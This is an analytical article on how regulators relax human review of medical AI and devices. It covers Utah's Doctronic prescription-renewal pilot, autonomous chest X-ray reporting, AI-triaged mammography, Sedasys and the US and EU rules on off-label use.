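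Most of the list consists of common drugs such as blood-pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

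### Three phases of review

The signed agreement sets out three phases:

- **Phase 1** covers the first 250 patients. A licensed physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase 2** covers the next 1,000 patients. The system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- **Phase 3** has no set end. Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

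The system becomes autonomous in Phase 2, because a patient may already be taking the tablets by the time anyone looks at the case.

Other accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare describes Phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases and Phase 3 as random sampling. Dinsmore says doctors check the first 250 renewals of each drug class, then a sample of about 10%. Part of the confusion arose because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy changed the rule. The office says the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs now advances separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions within it.

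The change makes the test stricter. The drug list has nine classes, and if those are the groups, they would need 2,250 reviewed prescriptions in total. Blood-pressure drugs could advance long before anti-clotting drugs, and their success would no longer free anti-clotting drugs from review. But a similar problem remains within each group. The anti-clotting class has five drugs, including aspirin, so rivaroxaban could move to Phase 2 based largely on aspirin renewals.

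The agreement also sets no figures that the programme must reach before moving to Phase 2. It lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy successfully, but the office, which must approve the move, can decide for itself what result is good enough.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. State officials said the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' more than 99% of the time, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). If that figure comes from the urgent-care study, it measures agreement on a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

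In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot itself. The percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* helps to distinguish those totals, and the last column below converts the percentages to a common base.

| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
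| First physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| At least one of two physicians agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 698 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician thought this overly cautious | 31% of escalated cases | 87 |

For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 22 renewals that neither physician was ready to approve on the information available. When the first reviewer disagreed, it was because they wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result, so these renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients.

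The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The agreement does not require them to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, so some may have accepted it too readily. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the AI didn't discover it, the reviewer might not have known either.

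The 97% figure has another weakness. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. No one reports rechecking the first physicians' approvals. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials wrote that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Testing that claim properly would require two independent reviews of the same cases, including those the first reviewer approved.

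Agreement rates also don't measure what happened to patients. After roughly three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave some information about safety in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to make the system misbehave had found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. These findings are reassuring about Phase 1 but much less informative about Phase 2, because a doctor could still catch the system's mistakes when they were collected.

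Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because its physicians had found many of the escalations too cautious. The office welcomed the caution in its data sheet and said the state was in no rush to reduce it. Retuning would weaken the evidence already collected, since the agreement rates would then come from an earlier, more cautious version of the system.

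### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the programme immediately. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find that a drug has stopped working, and that without this reassessment a patient might stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The letter dates the agreement to 6 January, the day of the public announcement, but officials had signed the agreement more than two months earlier.

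The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the office had adopted many of their suggestions. The state also criticised the board for issuing its recommendation outside a public meeting, but invited members to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

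This addressed the board's concern about current patients better than its concern about future patients, because the pilot is meant to test whether physicians can stop reviewing renewals in advance. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Axios that the company was taking part "in the process as designed" and that physicians would remain involved throughout.

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe. The College did not ask for the pilot to stop. It wanted researchers to test whether the system missed clinically important problems, as well as whether its decisions matched a doctor's.

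Relations with the board have since improved. The board now has an AI working group that meets with the office regularly and comments on proposals before approval. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that he did not want "any kind of infighting".

### Whether the system needs a patient's full records

Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's medical records. A full record may contain blood results, a new diagnosis or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug, and a list of filled prescriptions does not reliably show any of these. The office conceded in its memorandum of 6 May 2026 that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

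The office weighed three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain records or give the patient a free telehealth appointment before any renewal. It could make the company recommend these steps but let patients decline, with their reasons recorded. Or it could leave the rules alone. The office chose the second option. It noted that telehealth doctors and pharmacists already renew some medicines without full records, and that requiring these steps would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of adults in Utah.

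The office's case for the softer rule is weaker than it looks. One reason was that a physician reviewed every renewal in Phase 1, but that review is temporary. Another was that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. Yet the same memorandum proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file before a renewal and see a physician at about 90 days. It proposed a blood test and a similar visit for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and regular physician visits for long-term users of prednisone, a steroid. If Doctronic applies these checks strictly, they may protect patients better than the general rule about records would.

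The memorandum also criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. Companies in the programme must now insure themselves against harm from AI decisions or set aside their own funds to cover it, and they may not broadly disclaim liability.

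### Federal law

Utah can waive only its own rules, so the Doctronic agreement leaves federal law in force. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah maintains that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over medical software.

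The programme raises two legal problems. The first is that federal law requires a pharmacist to have an order from a licensed practitioner before dispensing a prescription drug. Utah puts a doctor's name on each renewal to meet this requirement, but that is not very convincing if the doctor has never seen the case. The second is whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA authorisation. The exemption for advisory software might cover Phase 1, but it seems unlikely to cover Phase 2. For now, the pilot seems to depend on the FDA choosing not to act.

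A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would address the first problem. It would let an AI system qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. An agreement like Doctronic's would satisfy only the state requirement. Utah officials are considering a similar division of work as a long-term option. One model in their slides for the board is a licence for AI systems, with the FDA evaluating their training and the state monitoring a "digital residency".

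### Later pilots and first prescriptions

Legion Health, which handles psychiatric medicines, was the second company to renew prescriptions under the programme. Its agreement sets numerical thresholds for reducing clinician review, which Doctronic's lacks. Clinicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests before Legion can send renewals without advance review, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. They must agree in more than 99% of the next 1,000 before they move to checking samples.

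In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots, for prescription refills, acne treatment and pelvic floor therapy, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported. August AI runs the refill pilot, and Expect Fitness runs the therapy pilot, which offers symptom checks and exercises. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's programme, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

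The acne pilot goes furthest, because the AI can start a treatment. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reported that the AI's maker, Nolla Health, charges from $4.99 a month and that the plan has three stages of physician review. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case. The state's FAQ largely explains the difference, since two Utah physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. If they agree with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the AI never misses a rule that should have stopped it, Nolla can apply to move to weekly retrospective reviews. In the third stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month.

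Nolla's system may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, a much stronger drug taken by mouth. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. A severe adverse event must be reported to state regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

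Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic had left injectable drugs off its list for safety, but would like to add diabetes medicines and GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, once the system was proven. That could be a reasonable next step or the beginning of label creep, depending on what counts as proof. Safe statin renewals would give a regulator little evidence about injections. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep" in the pilot, TechTarget reported, because companies may be able to change a tool considerably after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

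Outside checks are increasing. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the office has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data and announced the October pilots together with outside evaluators. Third parties will vet future applicants on clinical and technical grounds before approval. Officials told the medical board that they had about 40 new proposals. Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026. The office's FAQ describes any continuation as a new decision and does not record one.

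### How the tests compare with those for Sedasys

The FDA and Utah both planned to relax human oversight once results were good enough, but they chose very different results.

| Product | What reviewers count | Cases | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedasys, alarm study | Failures to respond properly to an alarm | 866 patients | None |
| Sedasys, larger study | Physical rescues by an anaesthesia professional | 7,430 patients | No more than 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence |
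| Doctronic, Phase 1 | Agreement between physicians and the AI | 250 prescriptions per drug group | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion, first phase | Agreement between clinicians and the AI | 250 requests | Over 98% |
| Nolla, first stage | Agreement with physicians, and missed stopping rules | Hundreds | At least 95%, with no missed rules |

The Sedasys studies counted dangerous events and failures to deal with them. Utah's main measure is agreement, in which a trivial difference of opinion counts the same as a dangerous mistake unless someone grades them separately. Doctronic grades its disagreements for risk, but the terms it agreed with the state set no limit on the number of serious ones. 250 cases are also too few to rule out a rare but serious error.

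The agreement rate also depends on how approvals are counted. Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals, which would fall short of both Legion's and Nolla's thresholds. Counting a renewal as approved if either of two physicians agreed raises the figure to 97%, which would meet Nolla's threshold but not Legion's. A state that has not fixed the threshold or the counting method in advance could pass or fail a system on the same cases.

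Utah's approach has a practical advantage over the Sedasys studies, which depended on hospitals that had little to gain from them. In Utah, a physician already reviews every Phase 1 renewal, so evidence builds up as patients use the service. Doctronic also has a strong reason to finish Phase 1, because it can then stop paying physicians to check each renewal in advance. That incentive makes it even more important that someone other than the company's own physicians judges the results.

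## Choosing which cases count as low-risk

Sedasys and Doctronic both began with cases that regulators considered fairly safe. The FDA limited Sedasys mainly by the patient's health, using the ASA classes, while Utah limited Doctronic mainly by a list of drugs. Some makers of imaging software instead have the software score every image and act alone only on those it scores as normal.

### Limits based on the patient

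Clinicians apply a limit on age, diagnosis or general health before the machine starts, which requires the patient's history and sometimes an examination. This kind of limit is fairly easy to audit, because an outsider can check the records later to see whether each patient belonged in the low-risk group.

Age and general health are only rough guides to risk. An age limit of 75 lets in a frail 60-year-old and keeps out a fit 76-year-old. ASA class reflects a patient's health more directly, but it depends on judgement, so two anaesthetists may grade the same patient differently. Neither limit detects undiagnosed illness. A man with undiagnosed sleep apnoea may be graded as a healthy Class I patient, even though propofol could block his airway by relaxing his throat.

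A few high-risk patients wrongly graded as low-risk can account for a large share of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic treats 100,000 patients it graded as low-risk, and that 2% of them are really high-risk. Complications occur in 1 in 1,000 of the truly low-risk patients and 20 in 1,000 of the high-risk patients. The 98,000 low-risk patients then have 98 complications and the 2,000 high-risk patients have 40, so 2% of the patients account for about 29% of the complications.

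More generally, if a fraction *p* of the group is high-risk and has *k* times the complication rate of the rest, the high-risk patients account for *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*) of all complications.

Looking for the hidden high-risk patients can therefore be better than shrinking the whole group. In this example, a screening question that identified half of them, and nobody else, would exclude 1% of the patients and prevent about 14% of the complications. Excluding 10% of the patients at random would prevent only 10% of the complications.

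### Limits based on the task

A regulator can instead list the tasks the machine may perform, as Utah did with its drugs. The regulator makes the difficult judgement about risk once, in advance. The software then needs only the name of the drug to apply the limit, and a pharmacist can easily check it.

But a drug's danger depends on who takes it. A blood-pressure tablet that is routine for one patient can harm another whose kidneys are failing, and the list doesn't distinguish between them. Utah's officials ran into this problem with anti-clotting drugs, and in the acne pilot they limited the patients as well as the treatments. A list of tasks probably needs some limits on patients too, unless every task on it is safe for almost everyone.

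### Limits based on the software's own score

Imaging software examines every image and calculates how likely it is to be normal, so nobody has to sort the patients beforehand. The maker or the hospital chooses a threshold, and the software clears any image that scores above it without human review.

Choosing a threshold means trading *sensitivity*, the share of abnormal images that the software holds back for a human, against *specificity*, the share of normal images that it clears. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes a Danish study that tried three thresholds. At the strictest, the software cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays and missed 0.1% of the remarkable ones. A looser threshold cleared 47.1% and missed 1%. The loosest doubled the misses to 2% but cleared only slightly more, 52.7%.

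ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first product to win European certification for reporting chest X-rays by itself. Oxipit announced the certificate in 2022. According to the consultancy Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, if ChestLink classifies an X-ray with confidence as showing nothing that needs action, it writes the final report and no radiologist looks at the image. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist.

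Oxipit tells hospitals to introduce ChestLink in three stages. They first run it on old X-rays and compare its results with the radiologists' reports, then let it report under supervision, and finally let it report alone. The Swedish imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit in April 2026, and Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends autonomous reporting for departments that already use the semi-autonomous version.

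A hospital may be barred from using a product even if it is certified. Autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the United Kingdom because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

### What studies of normal chest X-rays found

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the most informative recent study, tested a competing product, Annalise CXR, at five sites of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In this *silent trial*, the software analysed X-rays for a year without affecting patients' care. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Expert reviewers looked at the cases in which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses.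 Most involved lesions that were faint or overlapped with something else.

Storey and colleagues calculated a miss rate of 0.05% across all X-rays, including the 80% that the software held back and radiologists would still read. Among the X-rays that would have gone unread, the miss rate was 31 in 12,422, or about 1 in 400.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 earlier studies. The table below compares five of them with the NHS trial. The last column shows the number of misses divided by the number of X-rays cleared.

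| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared | Misses per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS hospitals, silent trial | 63,083 | 20% | 2.5 (clinically significant only) |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1.0 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.8 |
| Moscow, preventive check-ups | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.9 |
| Singapore, general hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 50 |
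| Denmark, hospital patients (ChestLink) | 1,529 | 8.5% | 77 |

ChestLink was much better than the Indian software at finding disease. It held back 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the Indian software held back only 67%. ChestLink looks far worse in the last column because about 72% of the Danish X-rays were abnormal, compared with 0.3% of the Indian ones. A program that cleared every Indian X-ray would have missed only three abnormal ones per 1,000.

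A low miss rate among cleared X-rays can therefore mean either that the software is good or that few patients were ill. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives a smaller example from an emergency department, where 99.7% of the X-rays that an AI cleared of a collapsed lung were free of one. Only four of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI missed one of them.

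The Danish figure also overstates the danger, because the researchers counted even old, harmless changes as abnormal. A "miss" could therefore be something no doctor would treat. RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, reported that the software correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%. Oxipit (2022) said in a press release that ChestLink cleared 36.4% of the normal X-rays in a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, and missed no critical findings.

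A normal chest X-ray still has no agreed definition. Nash and colleagues point out that a result that is normal for an old person with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young person. They want professional bodies or regulators to settle the definition before hospitals let software report alone. Until then, a software maker could clear more X-rays just by counting more findings as normal.

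Vasilev and colleagues had limited evidence for their conclusion that such software is ready for clinical use. Only two of the 11 studies they reviewed tested the software on X-rays as they came in, and Vasilev led one of those, the Moscow study. They report that the Moscow software had a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false alarms. But they apparently treated every X-ray that the software held back as if it were truly abnormal, which would inflate both figures. The 290 misses among about 315,000 cleared X-rays are more informative.

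### Oakden-Rayner's objection

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist who studies medical AI, objected to the idea of a low-risk "normal detector" in a 2022 blog post, *No Doctor Required*. She argued that the name makes people think the software deals only with low-risk findings. Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare* quotes her conclusion that regulators should judge such devices by "the worst mistakes they can make".

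To call an X-ray normal, the software must rule out everything that could be wrong with it, including lung cancer, a collapsed lung and a badly placed feeding tube. It therefore judges every patient, including the sickest, and the cleared group is low-risk only if those judgements are right. Each time ChestLink misses a tumour, it puts a cancer patient into the low-risk group, whereas a Sedasys patient was in ASA Class I or II regardless of how well the machine worked.

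Defenders of these products have several replies.

**Regulators already consider the worst harm a mistake could cause.** European rules put diagnostic software in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, and in Class IIb if it could cause serious deterioration. ChestLink is in Class IIb. Hardian Health guessed that this is because an X-ray that can wait three months in a backlog is hardly critical, and an emergency patient should have a more detailed CT scan anyway. This is not very convincing, because a missed lung cancer can kill, even if slowly. Hardian Health also noted that Oxipit had not said publicly whether ChestLink was meant for emergency patients, outpatients or both.

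Oxipit argues that its software acts only when it is nearly certain. A strict threshold does reduce misses, but the software calculates its certainty from the same image. If it cannot detect a certain kind of tumour, the tumour will not lower its confidence.

In the Danish study with three thresholds, radiologists' ordinary reports identified 87.2% of the remarkable X-rays. The software missed far fewer at all three settings. When the researchers set it to miss about as many as the radiologists did, however, more of its misses were critical. This difference would not show up in a simple count of misses. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thought the difference arose because radiologists take the patient's symptoms and circumstances into account, AuntMinnie reported.

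An X-ray is only one piece of evidence. In a December 2025 debate, which Carey reported in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, the radiologist Saurabh Jha compared it to a white blood cell count, which no pathologist checks by hand. Automatic reporting works if another doctor puts the evidence together. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The patient may not get one if a busy family doctor relies only on the automatic report.

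Jha's opponent in the debate, Warren Gefter, thought AI was not accurate or reliable enough to interpret chest X-rays without a radiologist, but he accepted that it did well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal ones. Experts may therefore disagree less about letting AI clear normal X-rays than about giving it full autonomy.

Oakden-Rayner's strong objection shows that the average miss rate is the wrong test, but not that autonomous reporting is too dangerous to allow. A regulator should ask how often the software misses each serious disease, and should require enough cases of each to find out. The NHS trial partly addressed this by having experts identify the clinically significant misses.

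### Mammograms that get less human attention

Breast screening offers better evidence, because women return for later screening and researchers can follow them between screenings. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, and many European programmes have two radiologists read each one. A programme can therefore use AI to reduce radiologists' work without removing them altogether.

Sweden's MASAI trial, which included 105,934 women, used software to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram in the AI group. The software scored each one from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.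 The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the AI method cut the reading workload by 44.3%.

The main test was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI method passed because the upper limit of that interval was within the 20% increase the investigators had decided in advance to accept. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, though AusDoc's headline called it a 12% cut. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with the same rate of false alarms.

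MASAI is strong evidence for giving low-scoring mammograms less attention. It isn't evidence for giving them none, because a radiologist looked at every one.

The AITIC study in Córdoba, Spain, compared two ways of handling mammograms from the same 31,301 women. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI method, nobody read those that the software scored as low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Because every mammogram also went through the standard method, radiologists could still catch a cancer that the AI method had missed.

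| | Standard double reading | AI method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms that radiologists read | 100% | 36% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women called back for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Cancers missed that the other method found | 54 | 11 |

These figures come from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). The detection rates imply about 30 extra cancers, but the counts of missed cancers imply 43, and the company does not explain the gap. Either way, the AI method found more cancers, and it called back about seven more women for each extra cancer it found. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, adds that the increases in detection and recall came from ordinary digital mammograms, while both rates stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional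 technique.

The AI method left low-scoring mammograms unread and had radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The gain in cancers found must have come from the second change, because leaving a mammogram unread can't reveal a cancer in it. A programme could keep that gain and still have one person look at the low-scoring mammograms, much as MASAI did. AITIC suggests that leaving them unread misses few cancers. If all 11 missed cancers were among the roughly 20,000 unread mammograms, about 1 in 1,800 of them contained a missed cancer.

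That count also leaves out cancers that both methods missed, which only later follow-up would reveal. ScreenPoint Medical says neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

Both the choice of threshold and its stability matter. In an earlier simulation, Dahlblom and colleagues chose the threshold so that it would exclude about half of the mammograms, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. This is a sensible way to explore savings, but in real use, who counts as low-risk would depend on the desired workload.

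A threshold can also stop working when the software moves to a new hospital, because a score of 3, unlike an age limit of 75, may not mean the same thing there. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who installed Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites needed to reset the threshold because the scores had shifted from those in their earlier data.

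### Why heart valves started with the sickest patients

Many new treatments, such as the transcatheter heart valve, go to the sickest patients first. This valve treats aortic stenosis, in which the valve that carries blood out of the heart becomes stiff and narrow. Surgeons traditionally opened the chest and sewed in a new valve. With the transcatheter method, a doctor threads a folded valve through an artery, usually from the groin, and opens it inside the old one.

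The FDA first approved Edwards Lifesciences' Sapien valve in 2011, for patients who could not have surgery. It extended the approval to patients at high surgical risk in 2012, and approved later versions for those at intermediate risk in 2016 and low risk in 2019.

The first group could reasonably accept a dangerous new valve because they had about an even chance of dying within a year without it. In the PARTNER trial of 358 inoperable patients, 50.7% of those who received standard care died within a year, compared with 30.7% of those who received the valve. But 5.0% of valve recipients had a major stroke within 30 days, compared with 1.1% of those who received standard care.

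Low-risk patients already had a good alternative in surgery, so the transcatheter valve had to do at least as well. In the PARTNER 3 trial of 1,000 such patients, 8.5% of those given the transcatheter valve died, had a stroke or went back to hospital within a year, compared with 15.1% after surgery. These patients were also likely to live longer, so it mattered how long the valve would last. Trials in people near the end of their lives could not show this, and doctors have relied partly on a national registry to follow later patients.

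A hypothetical example shows why the order made sense. Suppose a treatment prevents 40% of deaths from a disease but kills 2% of the people who receive it. If 50 out of 100 patients would die without it, treating all 100 prevents 20 deaths and causes about two. If only three would die without it, treating all 100 prevents about one death and causes about two, so the treatment does more harm than good.

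Removing a clinician's review has the opposite pattern, because the sickest patients need the review most. Suppose a doctor who checks prescription renewals prevents serious harm in 1 in 100 renewals for frail patients and 1 in 10,000 for healthy ones, and that the software would catch none of these cases. Removing the check saves both groups the same wait for an appointment but does 100 times as much harm to the frail patients, so it makes sense to start with the healthy ones.

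### What low-risk patients gain

Healthy patients may not gain much from going first either, although some clearly do. Virginia Mason's patients recovered faster with Sedasys, and a patient in Utah may get a prescription renewal before the tablets run out. An automatic X-ray report could also end a long wait. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom had been waiting more than 30 days for a report.

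In breast screening, a woman whose mammogram no radiologist reads takes on a small extra risk, while the benefit goes mostly to women with higher scores, who get more of the radiologist's time. That may be worthwhile for the programme as a whole, especially if radiologists are scarce, but she should know about it. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

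Saving radiologists' time does not always help sicker patients. In the LungIMPACT trial at five NHS trusts, AI moved abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reported that this did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. The trial tested AI sorting rather than autonomous reporting, but it suggests that the wait for an X-ray to be read is only one of the delays before diagnosis.

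The case for autonomy is different where patients would not otherwise see a clinician. Gefter made an exception for tuberculosis screening in poor countries with many cases and few radiologists, where he thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. These patients are in a similar position to the people who were too ill for heart surgery, because without the machine they may get no diagnosis. For such patients, a regulator could reasonably allow autonomy in a high-risk group before a low-risk one.

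## Keeping use inside the approved group

About 37 of the colonoscopy patients who received Sedasys at Virginia Mason were in ASA Class III, outside the group for which the FDA had approved the machine. Their doctors were free to use it anyway, because in the United States an indication restricts the company that sells a device far more than the clinicians who use it. A regulator who approves a machine for low-risk patients therefore can't assume that only those patients will get it.

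### Whom an indication binds

Section 396 of title 21 of the US Code stops the FDA from interfering when a clinician uses a legally marketed device "for any condition or disease" on a patient with whom they have a legitimate professional relationship. The same section preserves the ban on promoting unapproved uses, so a Sedasys salesperson would have broken the law by recommending the machine for Class III patients, even though a doctor could legally have used it on one. Doctors may not market an off-label use either, as Cannavale, Santoni and colleagues (2013) note in *Malpractice in Radiology*.

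The maker does not have to stop off-label use that it knows about. Under a regulation it revised in 2021, the FDA does not treat a company as intending an unapproved use merely because the company knows that clinicians are using its approved device that way. A company could knowingly earn revenue from its software's use in frailer patients, as long as it did nothing to encourage that use.

Clinicians take on some legal risk when they treat a patient off-label. Cannavale and colleagues warn that if the patient comes to harm, the off-label use complicates any lawsuit, and an expert witness has to say whether it was justifiable.

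This law protects a clinician who chooses a device for a particular patient. When a patient signs up for an autonomous system through an app and the software accepts them, no clinician has made that choice. If the software admitted patients outside the approved indication, its maker would have trouble claiming the protection, because the maker would look much more like a company distributing its product for an unapproved use.

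### What the FDA can require beforehand

The FDA has some power over off-label use it can foresee. It can restrict who may buy a device and, if safe use depends on it, limit use to people with particular training or to certain kinds of facility. With Sedasys, it relied on Ethicon's contracts with hospitals to ensure that an anaesthesia professional was on site.

The FDA can also require a warning. When a company seeks 510(k) clearance, the FDA normally judges the device's intended use from the proposed label. If users are reasonably likely to put the device to some other use that could cause harm, section 513(i)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency clear it on condition that the label carries a statement about that use. For a program that adjusts blood-pressure tablets in healthy adults, the statement might be that nobody has established its safety in people with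 kidney disease. A doctor could still enrol such a patient, but would find it harder to claim afterwards that they didn't know this.

The FDA's strongest tool is a ban. In 2020, it banned electric-shock devices for treating self-injury and aggression, which a Massachusetts school was using on its residents, but left similar devices legal for other purposes, such as quitting smoking. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2021, holding that section 396 did not let the agency forbid one use of a device that remained lawful for others. Congress changed the law in 2022 to permit bans on particular uses, and the FDA proposed the shock-device ban again in 2024. The agency must still show substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. That is easier when a use has known harms than when nobody has studied it, and unstudied use is the usual problem when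 a device spreads beyond its first group.

### European rules on changing a product's purpose

European law puts more of the burden on the user. Cannavale and colleagues wrote that a doctor could use a device off-label to suit a specific situation, but that large-scale off-label use might count as malpractice unless an ethics committee had approved it and the patients were thoroughly informed. They were describing a directive that the EU has since replaced with its Medical Device Regulation. Under Article 16 of the new regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. This rule might apply to a hospital that made an off-label use its standing policy, but probably not to one doctor's decision about one patient.

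The EU's AI Act adds duties for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A deployer must follow the instructions for any system that the Act classes as high-risk. If a deployer changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that used a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency patients could take on those duties.

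A hospital that ran an adult chest X-ray program on children would probably not have to answer for the product as its provider, because the program was already high-risk. It would be breaking its duty to follow the instructions, which is a less serious matter. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices, so there is no record of how strictly national authorities will enforce them.

### How often doctors go beyond the label

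Off-label use can be as common as approved use. Drug-eluting stents, which American doctors began using in 2003, are mesh tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open and release a drug to stop scar tissue from closing it again. The FDA approved the first ones for previously untreated narrowings up to about 30 millimetres long. Doctors soon also used them in longer narrowings, branching arteries and old bypass grafts.

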